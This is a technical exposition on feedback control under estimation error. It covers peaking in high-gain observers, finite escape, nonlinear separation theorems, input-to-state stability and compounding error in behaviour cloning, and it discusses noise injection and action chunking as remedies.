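Removing terms that grow faster than the state, such as $x^2$, is not enough to prevent divergence. *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity* (Teel and Hespanha, 2004) describes systems that disturbances can drive to infinity even though their dynamics grow at most in proportion to the state. These systems are also *globally exponentially stable*, meaning that without disturbances $|x(t)|\le Ce^{-\lambda t}|x(0)|$ from every start, with fixed positive $C$ and $\lambda$.

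The discrete-time example has two states and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1(t+1) = h\big(x_1(t)\,x_2(t)\big)\,x_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = d(t).$$

The function $h$ is continuous, with $|h| \le 2$, $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=2$. In a control loop, $d$ could be what remains after the controller uses its estimate to cancel an unmeasured quantity.

Without a disturbance, $x_2$ is zero after one step. The product $x_1x_2$ is then zero, so $h$ is zero, and $x_1$ is zero after the second step. The state therefore reaches the target in two steps from any initial state.

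Now start at $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0.01$, and let the disturbance begin at 0.005 and halve at every step:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Disturbance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.00125 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.0000098 | 1 | 0.0000049 |

The product stays at 1, so $h$ stays at 2 and $x_1$ doubles forever. The disturbances add up to 0.01. If the state started 100 times further out, disturbances 100 times smaller would have the same effect.

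This is possible because the loop becomes more sensitive as the state grows. At $x_1=100$, changing $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 changes the next $x_1$ from 0 to 200. The next state is never more than twice the size of the present one, but the *difference* between two next states can be an arbitrarily large multiple of the difference between the present ones. The map is therefore not *globally Lipschitz*, which would require a single bound on this multiple for all pairs of states.

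Teel and Hespanha's continuous-time version behaves similarly. Without a disturbance, its state satisfies $|x(t)|\le 9e^{-t}|x(0)|$, but a disturbance that decays as $e^{-t}$ can make the state grow as $e^{t}$. Proportional growth prevents the state from growing faster than exponentially, which rules out finite escape but not divergence. The 2004 paper left open whether disturbances that decay fast enough are always harmless to systems of this kind.

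The disturbance could be the state of a stable system, halving at every step. A stable error can thus feed a stable loop and make the combined system unstable. This cannot happen with linear plants, because the matrix in the linear separation principle is block-triangular.

Astolfi (2007), in *A Remark on an Example By Teel–Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems*, argued that such instability may be nongeneric, so that simulations miss it. This can happen in the discrete-time example if $h$ rises linearly from 0 to 2 as the product goes from 0 to 1, falls linearly back to 0 at a product of 2, and is 0 elsewhere. If the product starts at 0.99 and the disturbance again starts at $x_2(0)/2$ and halves at every step, the product squares itself at every step. $x_1$ grows to about 36 times its starting value in seven steps and then decays to zero. With this $h$, only a product of exactly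 1 leads to divergence, so a simulation from random starts would show excursions followed by recovery. If $h$ instead stays at 2 for all products above 1, every start with a product of at least 1 diverges under the same pattern of disturbance.

A controller that avoids these failures does not always exist. In *Global internal stabilizability does not imply global external stabilizability for small sensor disturbances*, Freeman (1995) constructed a plant that a controller can stabilise from every initial state if it measures the state exactly. However, for every controller that computes its action from the current measurement alone, arbitrarily small sensor errors can make the state unbounded, so no fixed level of estimation accuracy is enough. In effect, far from the target, states too close together for the sensor to tell apart need incompatible actions.

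### Why a faster estimator can make things worse

The state escapes when $x_0e_0>1+k$, so making the estimator fast enough, by increasing $k$, prevents escape from any given start, provided that $e_0$ stays the same. But when an estimator infers an unmeasured quantity from other measurements, making it faster often increases its initial error.

Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, illustrate this with a double integrator with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$. The sensor measures only the position $y$, and the estimator is

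$$\dot{\hat x}_1 = \hat x_2 + \frac{3}{\varepsilon}(y-\hat x_1), \qquad \dot{\hat x}_2 = u + \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}(y-\hat x_1).$$

This is a *high-gain observer*. Its errors decay as $e^{-t/\varepsilon}$ and $e^{-2t/\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it faster. Suppose the plant starts at rest at position 1 while both estimates start at zero. The position estimate has to jump by 1 in a time of order $\varepsilon$, which corresponds to a velocity of order $1/\varepsilon$. The velocity estimate is then too high by

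$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(e^{-t/\varepsilon}-e^{-2t/\varepsilon}\right),$$

which peaks at $1/(2\varepsilon)$. That is 5 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 50 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Engineers call this *peaking*.

The controller is $u=-2\hat x_1-2\hat x_2$. With exact measurements, the first action is $-2$ and the velocity never falls below $-0.64$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the action reaches about $-100$. The spike is brief, but the area under the velocity error is 1 for every $\varepsilon$, so the spike always changes the velocity by about $-2$. Speeding up the observer therefore does not bring the trajectory closer to the one with exact measurements, although the loop still recovers because it is linear.

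A nonlinear plant may not recover from an estimation error that dies out. In the earlier example, $\dot x=-x+x^2(z+u)$, suppose that a faster estimator has a proportionally larger initial error, so that the error is $0.2k\,e^{-kt}$. From $x_0=10$, the state escapes to infinity in finite time only if $2k>1+k$, or $k>1$, which means that speeding up the estimator can cause escape. The state escapes at $t\approx0.073$ for $k=10$ and at $t\approx0.007$ for $k=100$.

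### Limiting the action

Khalil and Praly credit Esfandiari and Khalil (1992) with discovering that peaking can cause finite escape and with the standard fix, in which the controller limits, or *saturates*, its action to the range it needs in the region of interest. A very wrong estimate can then produce only a moderate action.

In the example, let $z$ be zero throughout, so that the correct action is also zero, and limit the action to between $-1$ and 1:

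| Estimator speed $k$ | Initial error | Unlimited action | Limited action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | returns to zero | returns to zero |
| 10 | 2 | escapes at 0.073 | escapes at 0.11 |
| 100 | 20 | escapes at 0.007 | rises to about 15, then returns |

At $k=10$, the state diverges even with the limit, because the wrong action lasts too long. At $k=100$, the wrong action lasts about 0.03 time units. Stability therefore requires both the limit and a fast estimator, although making the estimator faster without the limit made the closed-loop behaviour worse.

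For the double integrator, Khalil and Praly limit the action to between $-4$ and $4$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the controller then saturates for about 0.05 time units, during which the velocity can change by only about 0.2. With this limit, the trajectories approach those with exact measurements as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Sensor noise limits how fast the observer can be. Once the initial peak has passed, the estimation error is at most $c_1\varepsilon + c_2\mu/\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the largest noise value and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Choosing $\varepsilon = \sqrt{c_2\mu/c_1}$ minimizes this bound at $2\sqrt{c_1c_2\mu}$, so four times as much noise doubles the minimum.

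### Separation theorems for nonlinear plants

Combining fast observers with limited actions gives nonlinear counterparts of the separation principle. Teel and Praly (1994), in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, proved one for plants that meet two conditions. A smooth controller that measures the state exactly must be able to stabilise the plant from every starting state. The plant must also be *completely uniformly observable*, which roughly means that the outputs, the actions and finitely many of their derivatives determine the state, whatever the actions are. Then, for any bounded set of starting states, some controller that measures only the outputs stabilises the plant from all of them. This is called *semi-global* stabilisation, and a larger set may need a different, faster controller.

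Atassi and Khalil (2001), in *A Separation Principle for the Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, guarantee more for plants built around chains of integrators, such as the double integrator. The controller must give a bounded action for every estimate. If the observer is fast enough, the loop's region of attraction includes any closed, bounded part, chosen in advance, of the region it has with exact measurements. The trajectories also stay within any chosen distance of those with exact measurements at all times. Atassi and Khalil had proved this earlier for controllers that bring the state to a point, and the 2001 paper extends it to controllers that bring the state to a set, as in many tracking and adaptive control tasks. The observer may use a wrong model of the plant's nonlinear term, but exact convergence then needs further conditions, such as exponential stability of the loop with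 exact measurements.

In the proof that Khalil and Praly sketch, the limit on the control action also limits the state's speed, so the state stays in a region slightly larger than the one it starts in until at least some time $T$, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The estimation error falls below any required level after a time that shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. A small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the error small before $T$, and from then on the loop tolerates the remaining error.

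Like Goel and Bartlett's closed-loop theorem, this theorem bounds the distance between two state trajectories, but only for initial states in a bounded region and without sensor noise. It also relies on a parameter that can make the estimator arbitrarily fast and accurate throughout that region. A network trained on recordings has no such parameter, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

### Plants that escape before the sensor shows it

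The restriction to bounded sets is not a weakness of the proofs. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994), in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, give three observable plants that a controller with exact measurements can stabilise from every start and that no continuous controller with access only to the output can. The simplest is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2^{\,n} + u, \qquad y = x_1,$$

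with an integer $n$ greater than 2. If the controller measured both states, the action $u=-x_2^{\,n}-x_1-x_2$ would stabilise the plant everywhere.

Take $n=3$, no action and a starting velocity $a>0$. Then

$$x_2(t) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-2a^2t}}.$$

The velocity becomes infinite at $t=1/(2a^2)$, by which time the position has changed by only $1/a$. With $a=10$, the escape takes 0.005 time units and the position changes by 0.1. With $a=100$, it takes 0.00005 and the position changes by 0.01.

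Under any continuous controller that acts on the position and its own memory, neither of these can change much before the escape if $a$ is large enough. The action therefore stays within a fixed range while $x_2^3$ outgrows it. A faster controller can handle a larger set of starting velocities, as Teel and Praly's theorem guarantees, but no single controller can handle them all.

The failure depends on the sensor not detecting the escape. For $n=2$ the velocity can still escape, but the position then also grows without limit, and Mazenc and colleagues construct a controller that uses only the position and works from every starting state. Praly and Astolfi (2005) generalize this in *Global asymptotic stabilization by output feedback under a state norm detectability assumption*, showing that the semi-global result becomes global if the controller can detect the size of the state from the measurements.

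In another of the three plants, the unmeasured state is stable as long as the measured state stays at zero, but this does not help because the measured state does not stay at zero while the controller is working.

### Input-to-state stability

All these failures occur in loops that are stable with exact estimates. Such stability concerns only the trajectories without errors and leaves open what happens to trajectories that an error has disturbed. *Input-to-state stability* covers those too. With $d$ as the disturbance, it requires

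$$|x(t)| \le \beta\big(|x(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s\le t}|d(s)|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ decays to zero over time and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. The exponential version is

$$|x(t)| \le Ce^{-\lambda t}|x(0)| + \Gamma\,\sup_{s\le t}|d(s)|.$$

With the estimation error as the disturbance, the property rules out finite escape, because a bounded error implies a bounded state. It also rules out the divergence that occurs in Teel and Hespanha's examples, where the error dies out. The bound can be applied again from a later time, and because the error from then on is smaller, the bound on the state is smaller too. Repeating this step takes the bound to zero.

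The loop $\dot x=-x+e\,x^2$ is not input-to-state stable, since a constant error of 0.3 makes the state escape from any start above $1/0.3\approx3.3$. Changing the controller from $u=-\hat z$ to $u=-\hat z-x$ gives

$$\dot x = -x - x^3 + e\,x^2.$$

Whenever $|x|\ge|e|$, the term $x^3$ is at least as large in magnitude as $e\,x^2$, so the state shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. It follows that $|x(t)|\le e^{-t}|x(0)|+\sup|e|$, so no bounded error can make the state escape.

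With exact estimates, both controllers return the state to zero at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, and they differ only in how they respond to an error. The safer controller needs a strong action far from the target, about $-10$ at $x=10$, and the actuators may not be able to supply it.

Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, show that such a redesign exists whenever the action enters the plant's equations linearly and every state can be steered to the target. The resulting feedback makes the loop input-to-state stable with respect to errors in the action. Their controllers also tolerate small observation noise, which is compatible with Freeman's example if the tolerable noise shrinks as the state grows.

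Sometimes stability without disturbances is enough for input-to-state stability. Teel and Hespanha recall that a globally exponentially stable system with a globally Lipschitz right-hand side has an energy-like function $V$ that is roughly proportional to $|x|^2$. Without disturbances, $V$ falls at a rate of at least $c_3|x|^2$, and its slope is at most $c_4|x|$. An additive disturbance $d$ can raise $V$ at a rate of at most $c_4|x||d|$, so $V$ still falls whenever $|x|>(c_4/c_3)|d|$, which makes the system input-to-state stable. The systems that Teel and Hespanha constructed have no such function.

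Even when the inequality holds, a large error can produce a large state, so peaking can still cause a harmful transient. If the error grows with the state, the loop must also meet the small-gain condition. The property can be stricter than necessary, though, because it covers every possible error signal, including ones that the estimator would never produce. Praly and Arcak (2004) avoid this conservatism by not treating the estimator's error as an outside disturbance.

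### Comparing two estimators

Input-to-state stability bounds the distance from the target, but replacing an estimator raises a different question, namely how far apart two trajectories can get. *Incremental input-to-state stability* bounds that distance. For trajectories $x_a$ and $x_b$ with disturbances $d_a$ and $d_b$, its exponential form is

$$|x_a(t)-x_b(t)| \le Ce^{-\lambda t}\,|x_a(0)-x_b(0)| + \Gamma\,\sup_{s\le t}|d_a(s)-d_b(s)|.$$

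If both trajectories start from the same state, only the last term remains, and the amplification factor is at most $\Gamma$. In a stable linear loop the two properties are equivalent, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as a single trajectory. The plant $x(t+1)=0.99\,x(t)-0.21\,d(t)$ has $\Gamma=21$ for both properties.

A nonlinear loop can be input-to-state stable and still have an infinite amplification factor. The redesigned loop $\dot x=-x-x^3+e\,x^2$ is an example. Suppose two estimators have constant errors of 1.99 and 2.01, so their outputs differ by only 0.02. From $x=3$, the state with the error of 1.99 stays near 1 for about 30 time units and then falls to zero, while the state with the error of 2.01 settles at about 1.1. This happens because the equation has a stable resting point above 1 when the error exceeds 2, but not when it is smaller.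 From $x=3$, an error just below 2 and one just above 2 therefore lead to final states at least 1 apart, however close the errors are.

Smaller errors avoid this. The slope of the right-hand side with respect to $x$ is $-1-3x^2+2ex$, which is at most $-1+e^2/3$. If both errors stay between $-1$ and 1, the slope is at most $-2/3$, so two trajectories with the same error approach each other at least as fast as $e^{-2t/3}$. If the state also starts between $-1$ and 1, it stays there, and different errors can push the trajectories apart at a rate of at most $|e_a-e_b|$. The inequality then holds with $C=1$, $\lambda=2/3$ and $\Gamma=1.5$. Two such estimators whose errors differ by 0.02 produce states at most 0.03 apart. The guarantee needs a limit on each error as well as on the difference between them.

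The constant $C$ matters too. In Khalil and Praly's exponential bound for the high-gain observer, a smaller $\varepsilon$ increases both the decay rate and, for a velocity estimate, $C$ in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. This growth in $C$ is peaking again. The effect of sensor noise also grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

### Quadrotors at rising speed

In a linear loop with a Kalman filter, changing the control law does not affect the estimation error. Engelsman and Klein (2026), in *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence*, measured how far this independence fails for a simulated quadrotor. A quadrotor is *underactuated*, with four independent inputs but six directions of motion, so it must tilt to move sideways. Its filter linearises the equations of motion around the current estimate, so the filter's accuracy depends on how the quadrotor flies.

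They flew a figure-eight course with a standard controller and with an "estimation-aware" version, which adds a term computed from the filter's error covariance. The table gives root-mean-square position errors.

| Speed | Estimation error, standard | Estimation error, modified | Tracking error, standard | Tracking error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.92 mm | 2.10 mm | 0.12 m | 0.13 m |
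| 4.91 m/s | 6.45 mm | 5.24 mm | 2.54 m | 2.06 m |
| 10.64 m/s | 31.1 mm | 18.8 mm | 12.3 m | 7.81 m |

At low speed the two controllers performed about equally. At the highest speed, the modified control law lowered the estimation error by 40%, which is direct evidence that estimation and control interact. The tracking figures at that speed mean little, because the course fits in a box 10 metres long and a vehicle that is on average 12 metres from its reference is no longer following it. The stated speeds and lap times also imply course lengths between 46 and 117 metres for what should be the same course.

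Engelsman and Klein also computed stability margins from linear approximations around a steady turn. Between 2 and 16 m/s, the standard controller's phase margin fell from 54.2 to 38.5 degrees, and the modified controller's fell from 54.8 to 51.2. These margins describe only small deviations, so they cannot rule out divergence that starts far from the reference.

A follow-up paper, *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (Engelsman and Klein, 2026), compared six control laws at speeds from 1 to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s, the estimation error ranged from 0.41 metres with the best standard controller to 0.89 metres with the worst. The added term cut the estimation error by 20% to 33% and the tracking error by 15% to 24% at that speed, but changed neither by more than 4% at 1 m/s. This trend agrees with the earlier simulations, but for the same type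 of controller at about the same speed, the estimation error is 13 times as large as before and the tracking error is one-eleventh as large.

It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from the controller acting more cautiously when the filter is uncertain, as proposed. The added term uses the covariance matrix after dividing out its diagonal, which leaves only the correlations between errors in different states. If the uncertainty in every state doubled and the correlations stayed the same, the term would not change.

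## Learning a controller by imitation

Engineers also use recordings to learn the controller itself. In *imitation learning*, a network learns from demonstrations by an expert, which can be a conventional controller or a person steering a robot arm. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, uses supervised learning to fit the network to the expert's actions. The network then serves as a *policy*, a rule that turns the state into an action.

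A learned policy turns measurements into actions, as an estimator followed by a fixed gain does, so its errors feed back through the loop in the same way. For the plant $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$ and an expert that applies $u = -0.21x$, a network whose actions are 10% too weak makes the state grow without limit, just as an estimate that is 10% too small does. Researchers in imitation learning call this growth *compounding error*.

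That plant is unstable without control, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even if the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert.

Earlier theory showed that compounding error grows at most quadratically with the number of steps $H$ when actions are discrete, such as the buttons of a game controller. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step along the expert's path. It stays on that path until its first mistake and loses at most 1 per step from then on, so its expected loss is at most $H^2\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010. To reduce the loss further, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger,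 which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy visits, adds the answers to the data and retrains. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The quadratic bound is useless for continuous actions, because a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a function on an interval that a learner must infer from $n$ exact samples. The typical error shrinks as $1/n$, but the probability of a mismatch stays at 1.

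### Two plants that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

The core of their proof is a pair of plants with two states and two actions, $x(t+1) = A_i\,x(t) + u(t)$, each with its own expert $u = K_i x$. The matrices depend on a parameter $\mu$ between 0 and 1/2. At $\mu = 1/2$ they are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.75\\ -0.75 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_1 = \begin{pmatrix}-1.5 & -0.75\\ 0.75 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.875 & 0.75\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.875 & -0.75\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

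Both plants are stable without control, since the eigenvalues of $A_1$ are both 0.75 and those of $A_2$ are $-0.875$ and 0. Each expert satisfies $A_i + K_i = 0$, so it brings any state of its own plant to zero in one step.

If every demonstration starts with $x_1 = 0$, both experts apply the action $(-0.75\,x_2,\ 0)$ from the state $(0, x_2)$, and both plants move to zero. The two sets of recordings are therefore identical, however many demonstrations there are. But if either expert controls the other's plant, a nonzero $x_1$ grows by a factor of 2.375 at every step.

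A learner cannot avoid the problem by choosing something in between. A linear policy that matches the demonstrations must copy the experts' response to $x_2$, which leaves it free to choose only its response to $x_1$. If it adds $a\,x_1$ to the first action, then

$$x_1(t+1) = (1.5 + a)\,x_1(t) \ \text{ on plant 1}, \qquad x_1(t+1) = (a - 0.875)\,x_1(t) \ \text{ on plant 2}.$$

The first loop is stable only for $a$ between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and the second only for $a$ between $-0.125$ and 1.875, so no single $a$ stabilizes both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, $x_1$ grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step on either plant. An initial error of 0.001 then grows to 5.4 in 50 steps, as long as the linear model holds.

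Copying an expert can destabilise a stable plant. In plant 1, $x_1$ alone would grow by 50% a step. It stays bounded because the plant feeds $-0.75\,x_1$ into $x_2$, and $0.75\,x_2$ back into $x_1$ one step later. The expert's action cancels this internal feedback and replaces it with a different response to $x_1$. A policy that copies the demonstrations also cancels the internal feedback, but the demonstrations don't show the expert's response to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is zero in all of them. Doing nothing would stabilise both plants, so the gap metric between them would not reveal the difficulty, which arises only because the policy must also match the demonstrations.

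### From the pair to a theorem

A learner could copy these linear experts exactly on the demonstrated states, so $x_1$ would never leave zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where about half of the demonstrations start. In this region the expert's action is a nonlinear function of the state that the learner can only approximate, and the plant turns the learner's error into a nonzero $x_1$ at the next step. After $n$ demonstrations this error is about $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the function's number of inputs and $s$ is its degree of smoothness. With $k = 4$ and $s = 2$, four times as many demonstrations halve the error.

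Their theorem concerns *simple* policies. The mean action of a simple policy changes by at most $L$ per unit of state and has curvature at most $M$, and any randomness in the action is the same in every state. Ordinary neural networks with smooth activations fit this description. For a family of plants and experts, all stable with and without control, some algorithm achieves

$$\text{training error} \le C_1\,\epsilon_n,$$

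but for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one member of the family has

$$\text{execution error} \ge C_2\,\min\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

The training error is the policy's error on the expert's trajectories, and the execution error is the extra cost over $H$ steps when the policy controls the system. $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $H$ or $n$. The bound doubles about every 14 steps and is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. It stops growing at $1/(ML^2)$ because a learner could keep the loop stable by deliberately departing from the demonstrations, at a cost of at least that order.

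The growth rate follows from the matrix pair. With $\mu = 1/4$, the proof's lower bound on the growth of the best compromise is $1+\mu/4 = 1.0625$. The linear argument also applies to smooth policies, since they are approximately linear near zero. Because the argument depends only on the form of the final policy, the theorem also covers offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost, and longer demonstrations do not help. The result is worst-case, so a learner could still happen to choose a response to $x_1$ that suits the real plant.

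The restriction to simple policies is necessary for this family. Consider the plant $x(t+1) = \pm 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$ with an unknown sign. The smooth rule $u = kx$ multiplies the state by at least 1.2 in magnitude for one of the two signs, whatever the value of $k$. But a rule that alternates between $-1.2x$ and $1.2x$ brings the state to zero within two steps. Choosing between the two at random at each step brings the state to zero within ten steps with probability 1,023/1,024, but otherwise leaves it about 6,300 times its initial size. For a broad class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, in which the exponential growth stops at a level that shrinks with $n$, but more slowly than the training error.

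If the plant itself may be unstable, none of these tricks help in general. Each expert still stabilises its own plant, but every algorithm, including those whose policies are random, non-smooth or have memory, has an execution error on some member of the family of at least

$$C_2\,\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,\ 1\}.$$

The theorem requires $H \le \tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of states, so for a horizon of 50 steps the plant must have at least 37 states. If the plant had one state, a policy with memory could work out the unknown sign from the first movement.

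Many robot policies based on language models round actions to a finite set of values. This makes an exact match possible again, but the rounding error then enters the loop instead. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the plant is stable and the policy satisfies a condition they call probabilistic smoothness. The matrix pair shows that a stable plant alone does not guarantee this.

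### What knowing the plant would change

The lower bounds depend on the learner not knowing which plant it controls. If it knew it had plant 1, it could choose $a = -1.5$, and the loop would be stable. In general, a learner that knows the plant can restrict its search to policies that stabilise it, although that search may take a lot of computation.

Stability of the *learned* loop is enough because of a bound that Simchowitz and colleagues derive. Suppose the plant under the learned policy is incrementally input-to-state stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, so that a change in one action alters the state $j$ steps later by at most $C\rho^{\,j-1}$ times the change. Let the policy's output change by at most $L$ per unit of state. Then

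$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\times \text{training error}.$$

The proof compares a series of runs. In the first run the learned policy acts throughout, in the second the expert takes the first step, in the third it takes the first two steps, and so on until the expert acts throughout. Neighbouring runs first differ in a single action, taken at a state on the expert's path, so the size of that difference is an error measured on the training data. Both runs then follow the learned policy, and the difference between them shrinks at the rate $\rho$. Summing these effects gives the formula, so the bound does not grow by a factor at each step.

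Stability under the expert is not enough here, because the runs follow the learned policy after they separate. In the matrix pair, both plants are stable under their experts, but a policy learned from the shared recordings can make either one diverge.

### Falling loss, rising cost

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learning methods on a plant with four state variables, built from the first matrix pair with $\mu = 1/8$. They trained the policies on 8,192 demonstrations and ran each method from 16 starting states with five training seeds, for up to 32 steps. The expert always keeps the first state variable at zero, so the largest value of that variable measures how far a run strayed.

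With behaviour cloning, this measure rose during training while the loss on held-out demonstrations fell, so closed-loop behaviour got worse as imitation of the recordings improved. Over longer runs, random actions did better than every learned policy. Random actions disturb the state but do not form a feedback loop, and the plant is stable without one.

*Diffusion policies* did better than plain behaviour cloning. They generate an action by refining random noise in steps, so their randomness can vary with the state, and they are not simple policies in the theorem's sense. Diffusion policies that executed several actions in a row (an action chunk) did better still and showed no exponential growth. The plant was built to be difficult, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to real robots.

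Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the success of diffusion policies. In *Much Ado About Noising*, they compared diffusion and related generative policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks. They attribute most of the advantage to the combination of noise added during training and step-by-step computation supervised at each step.

### Demonstrations that leave the expert's path

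Since the failure comes from directions that the demonstrations never show, the most direct remedy is data that show them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning is safe when the expert's states are *well spread*, meaning roughly that at each step they have a smooth probability density that covers a region in every direction. The plant may even be unstable, provided that the expert's loop is incrementally input-to-state stable and both policies are smooth. The execution error is then at most proportional to

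$$H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\,\big(\text{training error} + \sqrt{\epsilon}\big),$$

where $C$ and $\rho$ now describe the expert's loop and $\epsilon$ is the probability that a state falls near the edge of the covered region.

The proof uses the same kind of induction as Dean and colleagues' theorem for camera-based control. If the two policies differ by at most $(1-\rho)\eta/C$ everywhere within a distance $\eta$ of the expert's path, the state never gets further than $\eta$ from that path. The rest of the proof shows that the policies agree near the path, not just on it. A smooth function whose average error is small over spread-out data cannot have a large error at neighbouring points, because it would have to be too steep. In the matrix pair, all the data lie on a line, so they place no limit on the slope across that line.

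A good expert makes this condition harder to meet. The two linear experts bring every state to zero in one step, which removes any spread in the starting states. Simchowitz and colleagues add that it should be enough for the states to be well spread when pooled over all time steps.

An engineer can also create the spread artificially through *noise injection*, which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The robot executes the expert's action plus a random perturbation of size up to $\sigma$, but the recording keeps only the intended action. For the matrix pair, a single perturbation would be enough to tell the two experts apart. In the state $(0.05, 0)$, the first expert applies $(-0.075, 0.0375)$ and the second applies $(0.044, 0)$, a difference that the unperturbed data do not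 show.

With half of the demonstrations perturbed and half clean, their theorem gives

$$\text{trajectory error} \lesssim \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{training error},$$

where both errors are sums of squares over $T$ steps and the omitted constant depends on the smoothness and stability of the expert's loop. The plant may be unstable, but $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that the curvature of the plant and the policies sets.

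The injected noise does not have to cover every direction, because it affects the state only through the actions, just as the policy's errors do. It therefore explores most the directions in which the loop amplifies action errors most. Clean demonstrations are also needed because noise moves a nonlinear plant away from its normal path on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that with perturbed data alone, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations there are.

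On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, noise injection matched DAgger and DART, which adapts the noise to the learned policy's errors. Noise injection needs only one round of data collection, while the other two use several. When the researchers recorded the perturbed actions instead of the intended ones, the learned controller failed badly at large noise levels. Smith and colleagues provide further evidence for noise injection, since they saw a drop from 86% to 5% on the cartpole when they removed disturbances from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues caution that random perturbations may not suit robots doing delicate work.

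### Executing several actions without looking

Unlike noise injection, which changes the data, *action chunking* changes the policy so that it predicts the next several actions from one observation and executes them before taking another. Using feedback less often can help here because the feedback comes from a flawed policy, although control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback.

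Zhang and colleagues prove this for plants that are incrementally input-to-state stable without control. They assume that each chunk is what some policy would do on a possibly inaccurate internal model of the plant, and that this policy and model are stable in closed loop. If the chunks are long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The minimum chunk length is proportional to $1/\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rate at which the effect of a disturbance on the plant decays.

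The matrix pair shows why a wrong model can be good enough when the policy acts in chunks. Suppose the real plant is the second one, but the learner has settled on the first plant and its expert. Under this model, the action $K_1x$ brings the state to zero, so the chunk consists of $K_1x$ followed by zeros, which agrees with every demonstration. If the policy recomputed the action from the current state at each step, $x_1$ would grow by a factor of 2.375 each time. With chunks of 12 steps, the harmful action occurs once and the stable plant then runs without control for 11 steps, so $x_1$ shrinks to 0.69 of its size over the chunk. In the reverse case, with the first plant and the second expert, it shrinks to 0.86. Chunks of 11 steps are too short, because in the reverse case $x_1$ still grows by 5% per chunk.

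Chunking does harm when the plant is unstable. On the plant $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$, an error grows nearly ninefold during a chunk of 12 steps. HalfCheetah is unstable without feedback, and chunking performed very badly on it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Many robot arms avoid the problem because the policy outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. The policy then acts on a plant that this controller has stabilised.

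Zhang and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to hang a tool. The demonstrations came from a trained controller that measured the full state. Success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action helped much less, so the gain did not come mainly from a better-trained network.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, attribute part of the benefit of action chunking to the age of the observations. They compared chunking with *delayed* policies, which compute a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. They also tried choosing the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in percent for diffusion policies on simulated manipulation tasks.

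| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

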